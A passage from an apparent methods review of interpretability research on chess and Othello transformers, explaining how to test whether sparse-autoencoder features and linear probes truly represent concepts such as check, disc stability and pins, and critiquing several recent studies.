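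In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) used image and language models to test 18 ways of scoring how well a description matches a unit's activations. They took the correct labels for each unit and either deleted half at random, which makes the description too narrow, or doubled their number by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases.

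Precision never fell when the researchers added labels, because a broader description fits at least as many firings. When they deleted labels, AUROC with the unit as the classifier, the version Du and colleagues used for stability, fell noticeably for only 53% of units. F1 fell for at least 93% of units in both tests. The failures were worst for units that seldom fire, which include most SAE features.

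F1 is good for catching descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, but it doesn't test whether a feature is real.

### The check features

Check has the best scores in the table above, with perfect coverage in the trained network and almost none in the untrained one. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features that counted as perfect classifiers for check under Karvonen and colleagues' metrics. The study was a five-day project for a training programme, and Kutasov and Steinberg warn that it may contain bugs. Many of the 30 features fired only in check but missed many checks, so "perfect" can't mean perfect recall for every feature.

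The autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which about 3,900 ever fired. Kutasov and Steinberg sorted the characters of 100 games into seven categories, such as the full stop after a move number or the "x" that marks a capture. For almost half of the features, nearly all firings above 20% of the maximum fell into a single category. These features therefore largely track position in the text. They suspect that many of the 30 check features have no effect on the prediction after a full stop, the only place where Karvonen and colleagues had scored them.

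Some of the features that fire when the king is in check are more specific than "in check". One fires mostly when a rook or queen attacks the king from above, and another seems to respond to the same pattern. A third responds to a bishop or queen attacking from the top left, a fourth to a rook or queen from the side, and a fifth to a knight. Almost all of them had exceptions that seemed random, and many of the other features had no intuitive description. These five features have high precision but low recall for "in check".

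Kutasov and Steinberg then encoded the network's activations with the autoencoder, set all 30 features to 0.3 of their maximum, and decoded the result, correcting for the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction error. A player in check is much more likely to move the king, so they measured the network's score for "K", the letter that begins a king move. The score rose sharply, whether or not the player was in check. The scores for characters that can't follow a full stop rose too, probably because some of the 30 features represent other places in the text.

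This confirms that the features' directions can push the network towards king moves. It is weaker evidence about any single feature, because the main test raised all 30 at once, and that combination of values may never occur in a real game. Kutasov and Steinberg also varied the features one at a time. One feature raised the network's output for "K" but also for "R", the letter for a rook move, so it may have different functions at different places in the text.

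Their most revealing test was to delete the "+" that chess notation adds to a move that gives check, as in "Nd4+". The sign is redundant, since the position already shows the check, and the network predicts it correctly about 97% of the time. Without it, the 30 features almost never fired, although the king was still in check. The network's rate of legal moves fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected a larger fall if the network had lost track of the check completely, so some of the information must be outside those features.

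In ordinary games, "is in check" and "the last move ends in +" are true in exactly the same positions, so even a perfect F1 score can't distinguish them. The untrained baseline didn't distinguish them either. A random network apparently doesn't carry the "+" forward to the full stop in a form that a probe can read, so the low baseline score shows that the trained network learned to carry some information forward, but not that it computed check from the board position.

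The features for particular directions of attack need more than the "+", because the sign doesn't show where the king is. The knight feature may need only the text, which contains both "N" and "+". One could test this on discovered checks in which a knight moves and the bishop behind it gives check. The text still has "N" and "+", but no knight attacks the king. One could also add a "+" to moves that give no check. A feature that fires on the false "+" is clearly responding to the character. Deleting the "+" from real checks would be less informative, because the features might stop firing just because the network never saw such text in training.

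In a comment on the study, its author warns that rare features are easy to misinterpret. Check is uncommon, so a random sample contains few examples of it, and people tend to compare a feature's firings with an equal number of random positions. For the feature with 95% precision described above, 190 of 200 firings would have the property, compared with only about four of 200 other positions. In this sample, the rule "it fires when the property holds" has an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.17 in the full data. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that mix top firings with random inputs. Comparing the firings with other positions in which the king is in check would show that the feature does not fire in most of them.

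### A matched test for stability

The features that Du and colleagues report for stable discs in OthelloGPT need the same kind of comparison. In their lists for layers 1, 2 and 4, the highest AUROC is for a corner. But a disc on a corner is always stable, so a high AUROC there can't show whether the feature tracks stability or only occupancy.

On an edge square such as c1, the two come apart. Take positions from the same move number, with an own disc on c1 and nothing on d1, and vary a1 and b1. Below, M is an own disc, T an opposing disc and a dash an empty square:

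```
     a b c d
     M M M -     c1 is stable, because the run reaches the corner
     M T M -     the opponent can flip c1 by playing d1
     - M M -     the opponent can flip c1 by getting discs on a1 and d1
     - T M -     the opponent can flip c1 by playing d1
```

A fifth group of positions has the same first rank as the third line, so c1 is unstable, but own discs on h6, h7 and h8 are stable. If no other discs are stable, this group has three own stable discs, as many as the first line.

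Each description of a feature predicts a different pattern:

| First rank | Own stable discs | Feature for the amount of own stability | Feature for a stable own disc on c1 | Feature for own discs on b1 and c1 | Feature for an own disc on a1 | Artefact that marks late positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `MMM-` | 3 | Strong | Fires | Fires | Fires | Usual rate |
| `MTM-` | 1 | Weak | Silent | Silent | Fires | Usual rate |
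| `-MM-` | 0 | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent | Usual rate |
| `-TM-` | 0 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Usual rate |
| `-MM-` and own h6, h7, h8 | 3 | Strong | Silent | Fires | Silent | Usual rate |

The two stability columns represent board-level concepts. The feature for b1 and c1 is a compound feature, and the feature for a1 is a single-square feature. A feature for an own disc on c1 would fire in every row, so distinguishing it from the artefact requires some positions without that disc.

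The groups should have equal numbers of positions at each move number, one position per game, and similar numbers of own discs on the rest of the board. The latest move should be away from the first rank, because some of the early-layer features He and colleagues found depend on the latest move and the disc it flipped. A program should confirm that c1 is unstable by finding a legal continuation in which it flips. Du and colleagues' labels ignore colour, so the test is worth repeating with the colours exchanged.

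The same positions can help show whether a combination comes from the network or from the autoencoder. Let $u$ be the encoder's weighted sum for the feature, before the ReLU step, averaged over each group. If the network's activations only add up a separate vector for each square, then

$$u(\texttt{MMM-}) - u(\texttt{MTM-}) = u(\texttt{-MM-}) - u(\texttt{-TM-})$$

because both sides are the effect of changing b1 from opposing to own. Stability breaks this equality. With an own disc on a1, changing b1 decides whether c1 is stable, but with a1 empty it doesn't. If the left side is clearly larger, the activations contain information about the combination itself. The autoencoder can't have created it, because up to this point it has only taken a weighted sum.

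A feature's firings alone would not show that the network combines information about two squares. Suppose that own discs on a1 and b1 each add 1 to the feature's input sum, and the feature fires when that sum exceeds 1.5. It then fires only when both discs are present, even though the network has not combined them.

Legal moves are a possible confound. In `-TM-`, the player to move can capture b1 by playing a1, and representing that would be useful to the network. Restricting both groups with an empty a1 to positions where a1 is also playable along another line removes most of the problem.

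Suppose a feature fires for `MMM-` and for none of the other groups. It may represent a stable disc on c1, or only own discs on a1, b1 and c1 together. We can separate these descriptions with positions in which c1 is stable through the other corner, with own discs from c1 to h1 and an opposing disc on b1. If the feature does not fire there, it does not represent stability on c1 in general. It could still be one part of a stability concept that the autoencoder has split, which would be more plausible if another feature fired for the run from h1. But "own discs on a1, b1 and c1" and "c1 is stable because of its connection to a1" describe exactly the same positions, so we cannot tell them apart by when the feature fires.

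## What probes can show

Probes read the network's activations directly, without an autoencoder, so they provide a different kind of evidence from a feature's firings. Researchers can use them to test whether the network contains information about a concept at a given layer, whether a feature points in the same direction as the probe, and whether the feature's activation is related to the concept after accounting for the contents of single squares. A clear positive result on one of these tests doesn't establish the others.

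### Whether a layer carries the concept

Researchers can test whether a layer encodes the concept of stability by labeling positions from thousands of games, training a linear probe on the layer's activations, and measuring the probe's accuracy on new games. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates positions with the concept from those without it. However, the network may never have computed the concept itself, because the probe can derive it by combining simpler information in the activations.

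A probe could detect a run of own discs from a1 to c1 without error even if OthelloGPT had never combined the three squares. The network represents each square's content along a separate direction, so the probe can add up "own disc" on the three squares and report a run when the total exceeds 2.5.

Some concepts can't be assembled this way. A disc on c1 is also stable if a run of own discs connects it to h1. Here M is an own disc and a dash is an empty square:

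```
     a b c d e f g h
     M M M - - - - -     c1 is stable through a1
     - - M M M M M M     c1 is stable through h1
     M - M M M M - -     c1 is not stable
     - M M - - - M M     c1 is not stable
```

Taken together, the first two ranks have the same contents on each square as the last two. If the rest of the board stays the same, any weighted sum of square contents has the same total over the first two as over the last two, so no threshold on that sum can separate the stable ranks from the unstable ones. A linear probe can get all four right only if the network has already combined information from different squares in the activations it reads.

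It is useful to compare the probe with a linear classifier that receives the true contents of the 64 squares instead of the activations. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence of a board-level concept. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built an artificial code that would make the comparison closer. The code gives each of the 192 square states a random vector of 512 numbers and encodes a board as the sum of its 64 vectors, so it contains every square but no combinations of squares. They used it for a different purpose, and nobody seems to have tried it with stability.

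Cao and colleagues probed for whether the latest move was legal, which does depend on combinations. They took moves from games of random legal play and swapped each one for an illegal move, so each legal and illegal pair of sequences differed in a single token. A linear probe on OthelloGPT's activations distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, which also had to identify the broken rule, was right 78% of the time.

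The second probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64, although the network represents occupied squares almost perfectly. This is probably because the probe has to relate the move to what was on its square beforehand, and this relation may lie along a different direction for each square. The network never saw an illegal move in training, so the first probe may partly detect unusual activations rather than illegal moves.

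### Random labels and untrained networks

A linear classifier that reads 1,024 numbers can normally fit any labels on up to 1,025 positions. High training accuracy on a small set is therefore not evidence that the model represents a concept, and even test accuracy can mislead if the test positions resemble the training ones. Training the same probe on random labels exposes both problems. If the concept is stability, the labels can be shuffled among positions with the same move number. Accuracy on new games should then fall to the level of guessing from the move number alone. If it doesn't, information is leaking from the training games into the test.

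A harder version of this control keeps the relevant squares but makes the rule arbitrary. The squares a1 to d1 have 81 possible combinations of contents. The experimenter randomly labels each combination yes or no, with about as many positions labelled yes as there are stable ones, and trains a probe to predict the label. If this probe does almost as well as the one trained on stability, the stability probe's success shows only that probes can learn many rules about those four squares from the activations.

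Training a probe on random labels tests the probe itself. To test what the network has learned, researchers can run the probe on an untrained copy of the network, as they can with autoencoders. If the probe reads a concept equally well from the untrained copy, there is no reason to think that the network learned the concept in training.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) shows why these controls matter. The researchers probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of an 18-layer chess transformer that reads a position as text followed by a move. They tested for six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. Accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers but typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

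If they are right, we should expect many deep-layer features without a human name. But the paper reports neither control, and the early accuracy may have a simpler explanation. Two of the six concepts are pawns advancing on the a, b and c files and pawns advancing on the f, g and h files. Since the input includes the chosen move, a probe might detect these from the move alone. Probing an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the early accuracy comes from the input.

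The low accuracy in deep layers is also hard to interpret. Besides two linear probes that read a single token, Lomasov and colleagues trained a small neural network that reads all 79. This larger probe could in principle imitate their logistic regression, yet it did worse in every comparison in their main table, scoring 62.3% against 79.6% for knight outposts on ordinary positions. So a probe can fail because it is hard to train, even when the information is there. In the deeper layers, the game-playing model may also have moved a concept to other tokens or stored it in a form that no linear probe can read.

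Lomasov and colleagues' other main result concerns Chess960, in which the back-rank pieces start in a random arrangement. Experts labelled 240 such positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions, which Lomasov and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. They report a drop of 10–20%, but the drops in their table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The samples are also small. With 40 positions that show a concept and 40 that don't, guessing would score between 39% and 61% in 95% of tests.

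### Comparing directions

Once a stability probe passes these controls, a natural next step is to measure the cosine similarity between its direction and a feature's decoder direction. Cao and colleagues note that two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035. But the best match to a probe among 4,096 random directions usually has a similarity of about 0.17, so a similarity of 0.15 found by such a search is no evidence of a match.

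Even a perfect feature can match a perfect probe poorly, because the direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Suppose the network writes concept A along $(1, 0)$ and concept B along $(0.8, 0.6)$. A probe for A has to ignore B, so it reads along $(0.6, -0.8)$, which is at right angles to B. The feature for A has decoder direction $(1, 0)$, so its cosine similarity to the probe is only 0.6. Comparing the probe with the feature's encoder weights is therefore also worthwhile, since those read from the activations too.

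Splitting a concept among several features lowers the similarity further. If an autoencoder divides the concept equally among 25 features at right angles to each other, each has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ to the combined direction. That is barely above the best chance match, even though all 25 features would be real parts of the concept.

A high similarity between a probe and a feature can also be misleading. A probe for stability probably gives a lot of weight to own discs in the corners, so a feature for an own disc on h1 would match it fairly well. One way to check is to project the 192 square directions out of both the probe and feature directions and compare what remains.

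The square directions are also related to each other. Lee and colleagues replaced them with a probe made of shared parts. It has a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each state (own, opposing or empty), and a linear map that turns the network's activations into a matrix $B$. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

A tensor product probe with 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each state has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and still classifies 99% of squares correctly. Multiplying its parts together gives a direction for each square and state, and these directions closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. A general method of compressing the linear probes to the same number of parameters reached only 85% accuracy.

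The square vectors also partly reproduce the layout of the board. For an average square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belong to squares next to it. The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on their artificial code, this separation explained 24% of the variation, so some of the pattern comes from the probe's design and from which boards are common.

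The exact angles between vectors mean little, because different vectors can produce the same scores if $B$ changes to compensate. Cao and colleagues found that the angle between two directions in their tensor product probe changed from 131° to 105° when they used a different random seed, while accuracy stayed the same. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT stores the board in this form.

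Their result affects how we should read a match, because a feature for a disc on c2 may also resemble the probes for b2 and c3. A feature that matches several neighbouring squares could therefore represent only one of them. This can't easily explain a match with c2, f7 and h4, which are neither close together nor on a common line. Lee and colleagues ask whether some SAE features represent interactions between parts, which would make them compound features, but they don't test this.

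### When probes work and features do not

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) compared probes on a chess network's activations with probes on its SAE features. They trained a 12-layer network on Lichess game records and a 12,288-feature SAE for each layer. The best probes on the activations classified 95% of squares correctly, while the best probes on the SAE features classified 88% correctly.

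The gap was much wider when they used the probes to edit the board. They took the piece the network was most likely to move, subtracted a probe's direction for that piece from the activations, and measured how much probability the network then gave to moves that would be legal without that piece. The average was 88% with the ordinary probes and 41% with the SAE-based ones. The SAE-based edits did almost nothing, since the unedited network already gave 41% of its probability to moves by other pieces.

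Davis and colleagues suggest that SAEs combine unrelated parts of the board whenever doing so improves reconstruction. This may be true of many single features, but it doesn't explain why a probe that uses all of them is less accurate. For any probe direction $w$, applying the probe to the SAE's reconstruction gives

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A probe on the features can therefore recover anything that a linear probe could recover from the reconstruction, however the features divide the board. The lower accuracy must be due to information missing from the reconstruction, or to the difficulty of training a probe on 12,288 inputs. These SAEs had only about 14 features active at a time, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces, so they may well have lost some information about the board.

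The edits may also have failed for other reasons. In one method, Davis and colleagues trained a classifier on the features and passed its weights through the SAE's decoder. This assumes that the weights used to detect a concept are also the right amounts of each feature to add when writing it. In the other method, they averaged the features separately over positions with and without a property, then decoded the difference between the averages. Apart from reconstruction error, the result is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Positions with a knight on f3 also differ from others in many other ways, so this vector might have failed even without an SAE, but they did not test that.

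A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to what later layers use. In this network the ordinary probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Davis and colleagues suggest that an edit in a later layer comes after the network has used the information.

Cao and colleagues' comparison of eight SAE designs shows that a successful probe reveals little about particular features. All eight were trained on activations from which a linear probe classifies 99.4% of squares correctly, yet they differed widely in how well they reconstructed the board. The probe result is the same for all of them, so it can't show which SAE has a feature for a given concept.

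SAE features can still be useful together when individual ones are obscure. Cao and colleagues also built a detector for illegal moves that needs no labelled examples of them. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next and flags unusually short steps. Its AUROC was 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best SAE. The labelled probe reached 0.94, though on a different set of positions. The detector combines 8,192 features into one distance, so its improvement over the raw activations doesn't show that any particular feature represents the rules.

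### Adding the concept to a prediction from single squares

To find out whether a particular feature is related to a concept beyond the contents of single squares, one can use a regression, which predicts the feature's activation from other quantities. For a suspected stability feature in OthelloGPT, the test has six steps:

1. Take one position from each of many games, and divide the games into a training set and a test set.
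2. For each position, record the feature's activation $a$, the 192 square states $x_{s,c}$ as zeros and ones, the move number $t$, and the concept $g$, which is 1 if the disc in question is stable and 0 otherwise.
3. On the training games, fit a baseline that uses only the squares and the move number:

$$\hat{a} = \beta_0 + \sum_{s,c} \beta_{s,c}\, x_{s,c} + \gamma_t$$

4. Add a term $\delta g$ for the concept and fit the formula again.
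5. On the test games, compute the share of the activation's variance that each formula explains, $R^2$. The gain is the second $R^2$ minus the first.
6. Shuffle $g$ among positions with the same move number and repeat. The gain should now be close to zero.

Each move number has its own term $\gamma_t$, because a feature might peak at move 30 and be weak before and after. Adding the latest move to the baseline also makes sense, since some features in early layers depend on it.

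A gain rules out a feature that is just a weighted sum of single squares and the move number, but it doesn't rule out a compound feature. Suppose that a1, b1 and c1 each hold an own disc half the time, independently of one another, and that c1 counts as stable when all three do. The next table gives the $R^2$ for three features whose activation is 1 when they fire. "Pairs" means that the baseline also has a term for each pair of own discs.

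| Feature fires for own discs on | Squares | Squares and stability | Squares and pairs | Squares, pairs and stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| b1 and c1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a1, b1 and c1 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The feature for b1 and c1 ignores a1, so it doesn't track stability. Adding stability still raises its $R^2$ by 0.08, because a weighted sum of board squares can't express "b1 and c1" and stability, which includes that combination, helps correct the error. When the baseline has terms for pairs, the gain disappears for this feature but remains at 0.14 for the feature that needs all three discs.

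Extending the baseline to every combination is impractical. A full Othello board needs 8,064 terms for pairs of squares and 333,312 for triples. One could include only combinations along lines, or use short decision trees like those Singh and colleagues fitted to neurons. A completely flexible baseline would make the comparison useless, because stability is a function of the 64 squares and could never add anything. The regression can only compare descriptions of limited length. If one term for stability predicts as well on new games as hundreds of terms for combinations, stability is the better description.

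As in the matched test for stability, it helps to repeat the analysis on the encoder's weighted sum before the ReLU, because a gain there can't come from the autoencoder's threshold.

A feature that shows no gain may still track a different concept or a rule about a few squares that nobody thought to include. If every formula tried gives a low $R^2$, the feature is more likely to be an artefact, but a feature that follows a long rule could also give low scores.

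If a chess feature marks one popular opening, and pins are unusually common in that opening, adding pins to the formula may improve its predictions in new games that begin the same way, even though the feature marks the opening rather than pins. The test set should therefore contain different games from the training set and include openings that the training set lacks.

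## What changing the feature can show

A feature can fire reliably when a concept is present, and match a probe's output, even if no later layer uses the feature. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the feature's activation while the network processes a position and see what happens to the output.

### Removing, adding and copying

Ablation removes a feature's contribution. With an SAE on a move-sequence model, it takes four steps:

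1. Run the network on a game up to the autoencoder's layer and keep the activation vector $h$.
2. Encode $h$ and note the feature's activation $a$.
3. Subtract $a\,d$ from $h$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed vector and compare the move probabilities with the original ones.

The third step leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Replacing $h$ with the decoded edited features would mix the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error.

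Steering adds or subtracts a different multiple of $d$, as Lin and colleagues did in Leela. Patching replaces $a$ with the value the feature has on a different board. If the two boards differ by one disc, the result shows how much of that disc's influence on the output passes through the feature. Researchers also patch larger parts of a network, such as the whole vector for one square.

### What each reading predicts

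If the feature for c2, f7 and h4 stands for a board-level concept, removing it should shift the moves or the evaluation that depend on that concept, on many boards with discs in different places. This is hard to test for disc stability in OthelloGPT, because the network doesn't evaluate positions and a stable disc, one that can't be flipped, has no special effect on which moves are legal. A test could look later in the game, where the network might start treating a stable disc as flipped.

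A compound feature should affect a few specific moves. If the feature detects three of the lines that make h7 legal, removing it should lower the probability of h7 on boards where the move is legal only because of one of those lines. The probabilities of other moves should hardly change.

Removing an artefact feature should do no more than removing a random direction of equal size. For a small edit, the change in a move's logit (its score before the network converts scores into probabilities) is approximately

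$$\Delta \approx -a\,(g \cdot d)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to $h$. For a random $d$ in 512 dimensions, the change is typically about $a\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{512}$, or 4% of the largest change that an edit of this length could cause. Othello has 60 possible moves, and the most affected one will often change by about two and a half times the typical amount by luck. A fair comparison therefore sets the feature's largest effect against the largest effect of each random direction.

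Even so, random directions are probably too weak a control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an autoencoder's features lie along the directions where they vary most. Later layers are probably more sensitive to those directions too. A stricter control would use the difference between the activations of two unrelated positions from the same move number, scaled to the same length as the change to the feature.

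Removing a feature can have a large effect even if the feature is an artefact that bundles several squares. If the autoencoder merged three separate vectors for own discs on c2, f7 and h4, removing the feature subtracts all three vectors, and the network loses the information about all three discs. Removing the single-square vectors one at a time helps detect this. The three effects on each move's logit should roughly add up to the effect of removing the feature if later layers use the squares separately, but not if they use the combination. For example, on a board where two lines make h7 legal, breaking either line might change little, while breaking both removes the move.

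### A six-by-six Othello network

In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (University of California, Los Angeles), Zhang (2026) both described features and intervened on them. The transformer has six layers, uses 128-dimensional vectors, and was trained on about 5.7 million random games on a six-by-six board. When $k$ moves are legal, an average of 99.62% of its top $k$ predictions are legal.

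Zhang trained a transcoder and an SAE for each layer. Each had 8,192 features, many of which never fired. Training penalised the number of active features and the errors in the network's next-move predictions with the transcoder or SAE in place, but not poor reconstruction of the activations. The accuracy of these predictions stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%.

For each feature that fired often enough, Zhang then fitted a decision tree to predict when it fires, using up to ten questions from a list of about 700 yes-or-no facts. The facts include the contents of squares, the discs just flipped, the last six moves and the number of legal moves. The table shows the share of features whose tree exceeded an F1 score of 0.99 or 0.90:

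| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | SAE, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | SAE, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 35.8% | 84.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% | 75.7% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 67.5% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% | 48.7% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 70.8% | 43.3% |

Near-perfect matches become rare in later layers, which Zhang interprets as a shift from simple facts to complex representations. Matches at the looser threshold don't decline as steadily. Most features in the last transcoder still have a fairly accurate tree, but Zhang notes that many of these trees are too deep for a person to understand.

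The scores may also be too high, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature fires and where it doesn't. As with the features for check, such a sample can make a rule for a rare feature look much more accurate than it is in ordinary games.

To find out why some features had no good tree, Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which average the predictions of 100 trees. Both methods exceeded 0.90 for about 70% of features, although the counts behind the table give only about 50% for the SAEs. Neither method exceeded 0.90 for 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of SAE features. Zhang argues that these features represent concepts missing from the vocabulary of 700 facts. Zhang also attributes the unexplained features to the network rather than to training, because the transcoders and SAEs preserve the network's accuracy.

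That conclusion is too strong, because both methods would also fail on an artefact feature. Good predictions don't guarantee good features either, since different sets of features can supply the information that later layers use. Zhang found a transcoder feature with 29 duplicates and suspects that training produced them. The unexplained features could be a mixture of unfamiliar concepts, compound features and artefacts.

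The thesis tests six interventions, all on one 32-move game. The squares have numbers from 0 to 35:

| Change | Layer | Effect on probability |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the activations for "latest move is 32" and "latest move is 18" (transcoder) | 0 | Move legal only after 18: from 0.05% to 14.1% |
| Remove nine features for the contents of square 8 (transcoder) | 4 | Move legal only without the opposing disc there: from 0.02% to 7.37% |
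| Remove "19 not yet played" at one point in the game (transcoder) | 0 | Move to 19: from 40.5% to 21.4% |
| Remove a feature whose tree is eight questions deep (transcoder) | 1 | All legal moves together: from 75.1% to 91.4% |
| Remove "16 not yet played" (SAE) | 2 | Move to 16: down by over 90% at all 14 points where it is legal |
| Remove ten features for an opposing disc on square 20 (SAE) | 4 | Moves legal only without that disc: from 20.0% to 34.1% |

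Most of these changes go in the direction the descriptions predict. Their direction is better evidence than their size, because random damage would be unlikely to favour the one move that becomes legal on the imagined board. But the edit for square 8 was far from complete, since the combined probability of moves that require the opposing disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%.

As a control for the edits to squares 8 and 20, Zhang removed an unrelated feature, and the probabilities barely changed. This is a weak control unless the unrelated feature was about as active as the features being tested. A random direction of equal length would have been a stricter control.

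The feature with the eight-question rule most resembles a compound feature, because its rule combines past moves, the board and flipped discs. Removing the feature lowered the probability of one illegal move from 19.6% to 6.2%, so it contributed to a mistake in that position. But one position isn't enough to show that the feature's effects follow its rule. Zhang chose features with accurate descriptions for these experiments, so the results provide no direct evidence about unexplained features.

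### The placebo for pins

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, presented at a 2026 workshop, tests a chess concept, the absolute pin, against a more demanding control. In an absolute pin, a piece shields its own king from a bishop, rook or queen and so can't legally leave the line between them. The model is a 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without searching through future moves.

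A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines: a probe on a plain encoding of the pieces' positions, a probe on an untrained network, and a probe trained on random labels. The researchers then computed the difference between the average activations with and without a pin and shifted the activations in that direction. This changed the network's value prediction, its estimate of how good the position is for the player. On their own, these two results might suggest that the network uses its representation of pins to judge positions.

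The placebo was a direction for a broader property, that a bishop, rook or queen is geometrically aligned with a king, which is necessary but not sufficient for a pin. Edits of equal size changed the value prediction more along the placebo direction than along the pin direction. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the placebo's effect can't have come mainly from a component along the pin direction.

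The placebo concept, a rook aligned with a king, often matters in chess, and the network may well use it. The pin direction may therefore still be meaningful, but its large effect on the value can't identify the concept as a pin, since the placebo direction has a larger effect. A comparison with random directions wouldn't have revealed this problem, and the study lists such comparisons among the kinds of evidence that can overstate what a representation does.

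The second control tested whether the network's choice of move changed. The network predicts value by choosing among ranges, or buckets, so a small shift can change the bucket. When the researchers scored each possible move, the recommended move rarely changed, although the bucket changed much more often.

Suppose that the buckets are two percentage points wide and that three moves have winning chances of 61%, 55% and 43%. If an edit lowers each chance by two points, all three moves land in a different bucket, but the first move is still the best.

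Changing the network's representation of a pin should mainly affect the scores of moves by the pinned piece and captures of pieces it appears to defend. Those moves may seldom be the best ones, so if the network still recommends the same move, that is weaker evidence than the placebo result against the idea that the feature represents a pin. A more direct test would compare the scores of those moves with those of unrelated moves.

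The probe and the edits also worked best at different layers, both in this network and in a version with 9 million parameters.

### A fork detector that graded knight moves

An intervention can point to the wrong concept even when its effect is large and confined to one part of the network. *Fork around and find out part 2* searches the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3 for the part that finds knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. Removing one attention head in layer 5 lowered the logit of a fork of king and queen by 2.94 on average, and the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of 100 positions. Removing any other head in that layer lowered the logit by at most 0.14.

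But all the moves in this test were knight moves, so the head might have responded to the knight instead of the fork. *Fork around and find out part 3* removed the same head in positions with other kinds of moves:

| Move | Average change in its logit without the head |
|---|---|
| Pawn forks king and queen | +0.10 |
| Good knight move that creates a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
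| Bad knight move that creates a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

The head hardly affects pawn forks, and it affects many knight moves that aren't forks. It seems to support good knight moves and suppress bad ones, so the study renames it a "knight move auditor". The new name emphasises the suppression of pointless moves, although the head's largest effect by far is its support for forks.

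Removing an SAE feature only on boards where its supposed concept is present can't rule out that the feature represents something else those boards have in common. Researchers also need to test boards where the concept appears without the properties that usually accompany it, and boards where those properties appear without the concept.

### Other ways an effect can mislead

Later layers can respond strangely to activations that never occur in normal play. SAE activations are never negative, but steering with $\alpha = -2$ makes the feature's contribution $-a\,d$. Setting many features at once can also create combinations that no board produces, as may have happened when Kutasov and Steinberg raised all 30 check features together. Patching in values from real boards reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the new value may conflict with the rest of the activations.

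Directions can also overlap. If a later layer reads a different concept along a direction $w$ of length one, removing the feature changes that reading by

$$-a\,(d \cdot w)$$

With $a = 4$ and a cosine similarity of 0.3 between $d$ and $w$, the reading falls by 1.2, even though the feature doesn't represent that concept. This could happen in OthelloGPT, where Lee and colleagues found that directions for neighbouring squares are similar, so removing a feature for c2 might affect moves that depend on b2 or c3.

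One remedy is to subtract only the part of the feature's contribution that lies outside the directions for single squares. If the predicted moves still change, the effect doesn't come from overlap with those directions. If they no longer change, the feature may have acted through single squares, or excluding those directions may have also excluded part of a real combination.

### Which squares matter in Leela

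Patching a whole square can show where the network holds the information that a move depends on. Jenner and colleagues did this in 2024, patching one square in one layer at a time. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of Leela didn't. For each puzzle, they generated many small changes to the board and selected those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version. They wanted changes that matter only to a player who looks ahead.

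In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the landing square of the player's second move became important, and in the late layers it was the landing square of the move Leela was about to make. In the tenth layer, the average effect of patching the second move's landing square was enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%.

A single attention head in layer 12 carries some of the information between these squares. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one entry in its attention pattern that lets the landing square of the first move receive information from the landing square of the second. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

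Such a map helps with a feature that fires on a square with no obvious role. If patching that square changes the move, something stored there matters, but the patch replaces all the features on the square, so it doesn't show which one is responsible. Removing the features one at a time would narrow it down. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, so a square that has no effect in these positions may still matter in quiet ones.

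### When nothing happens

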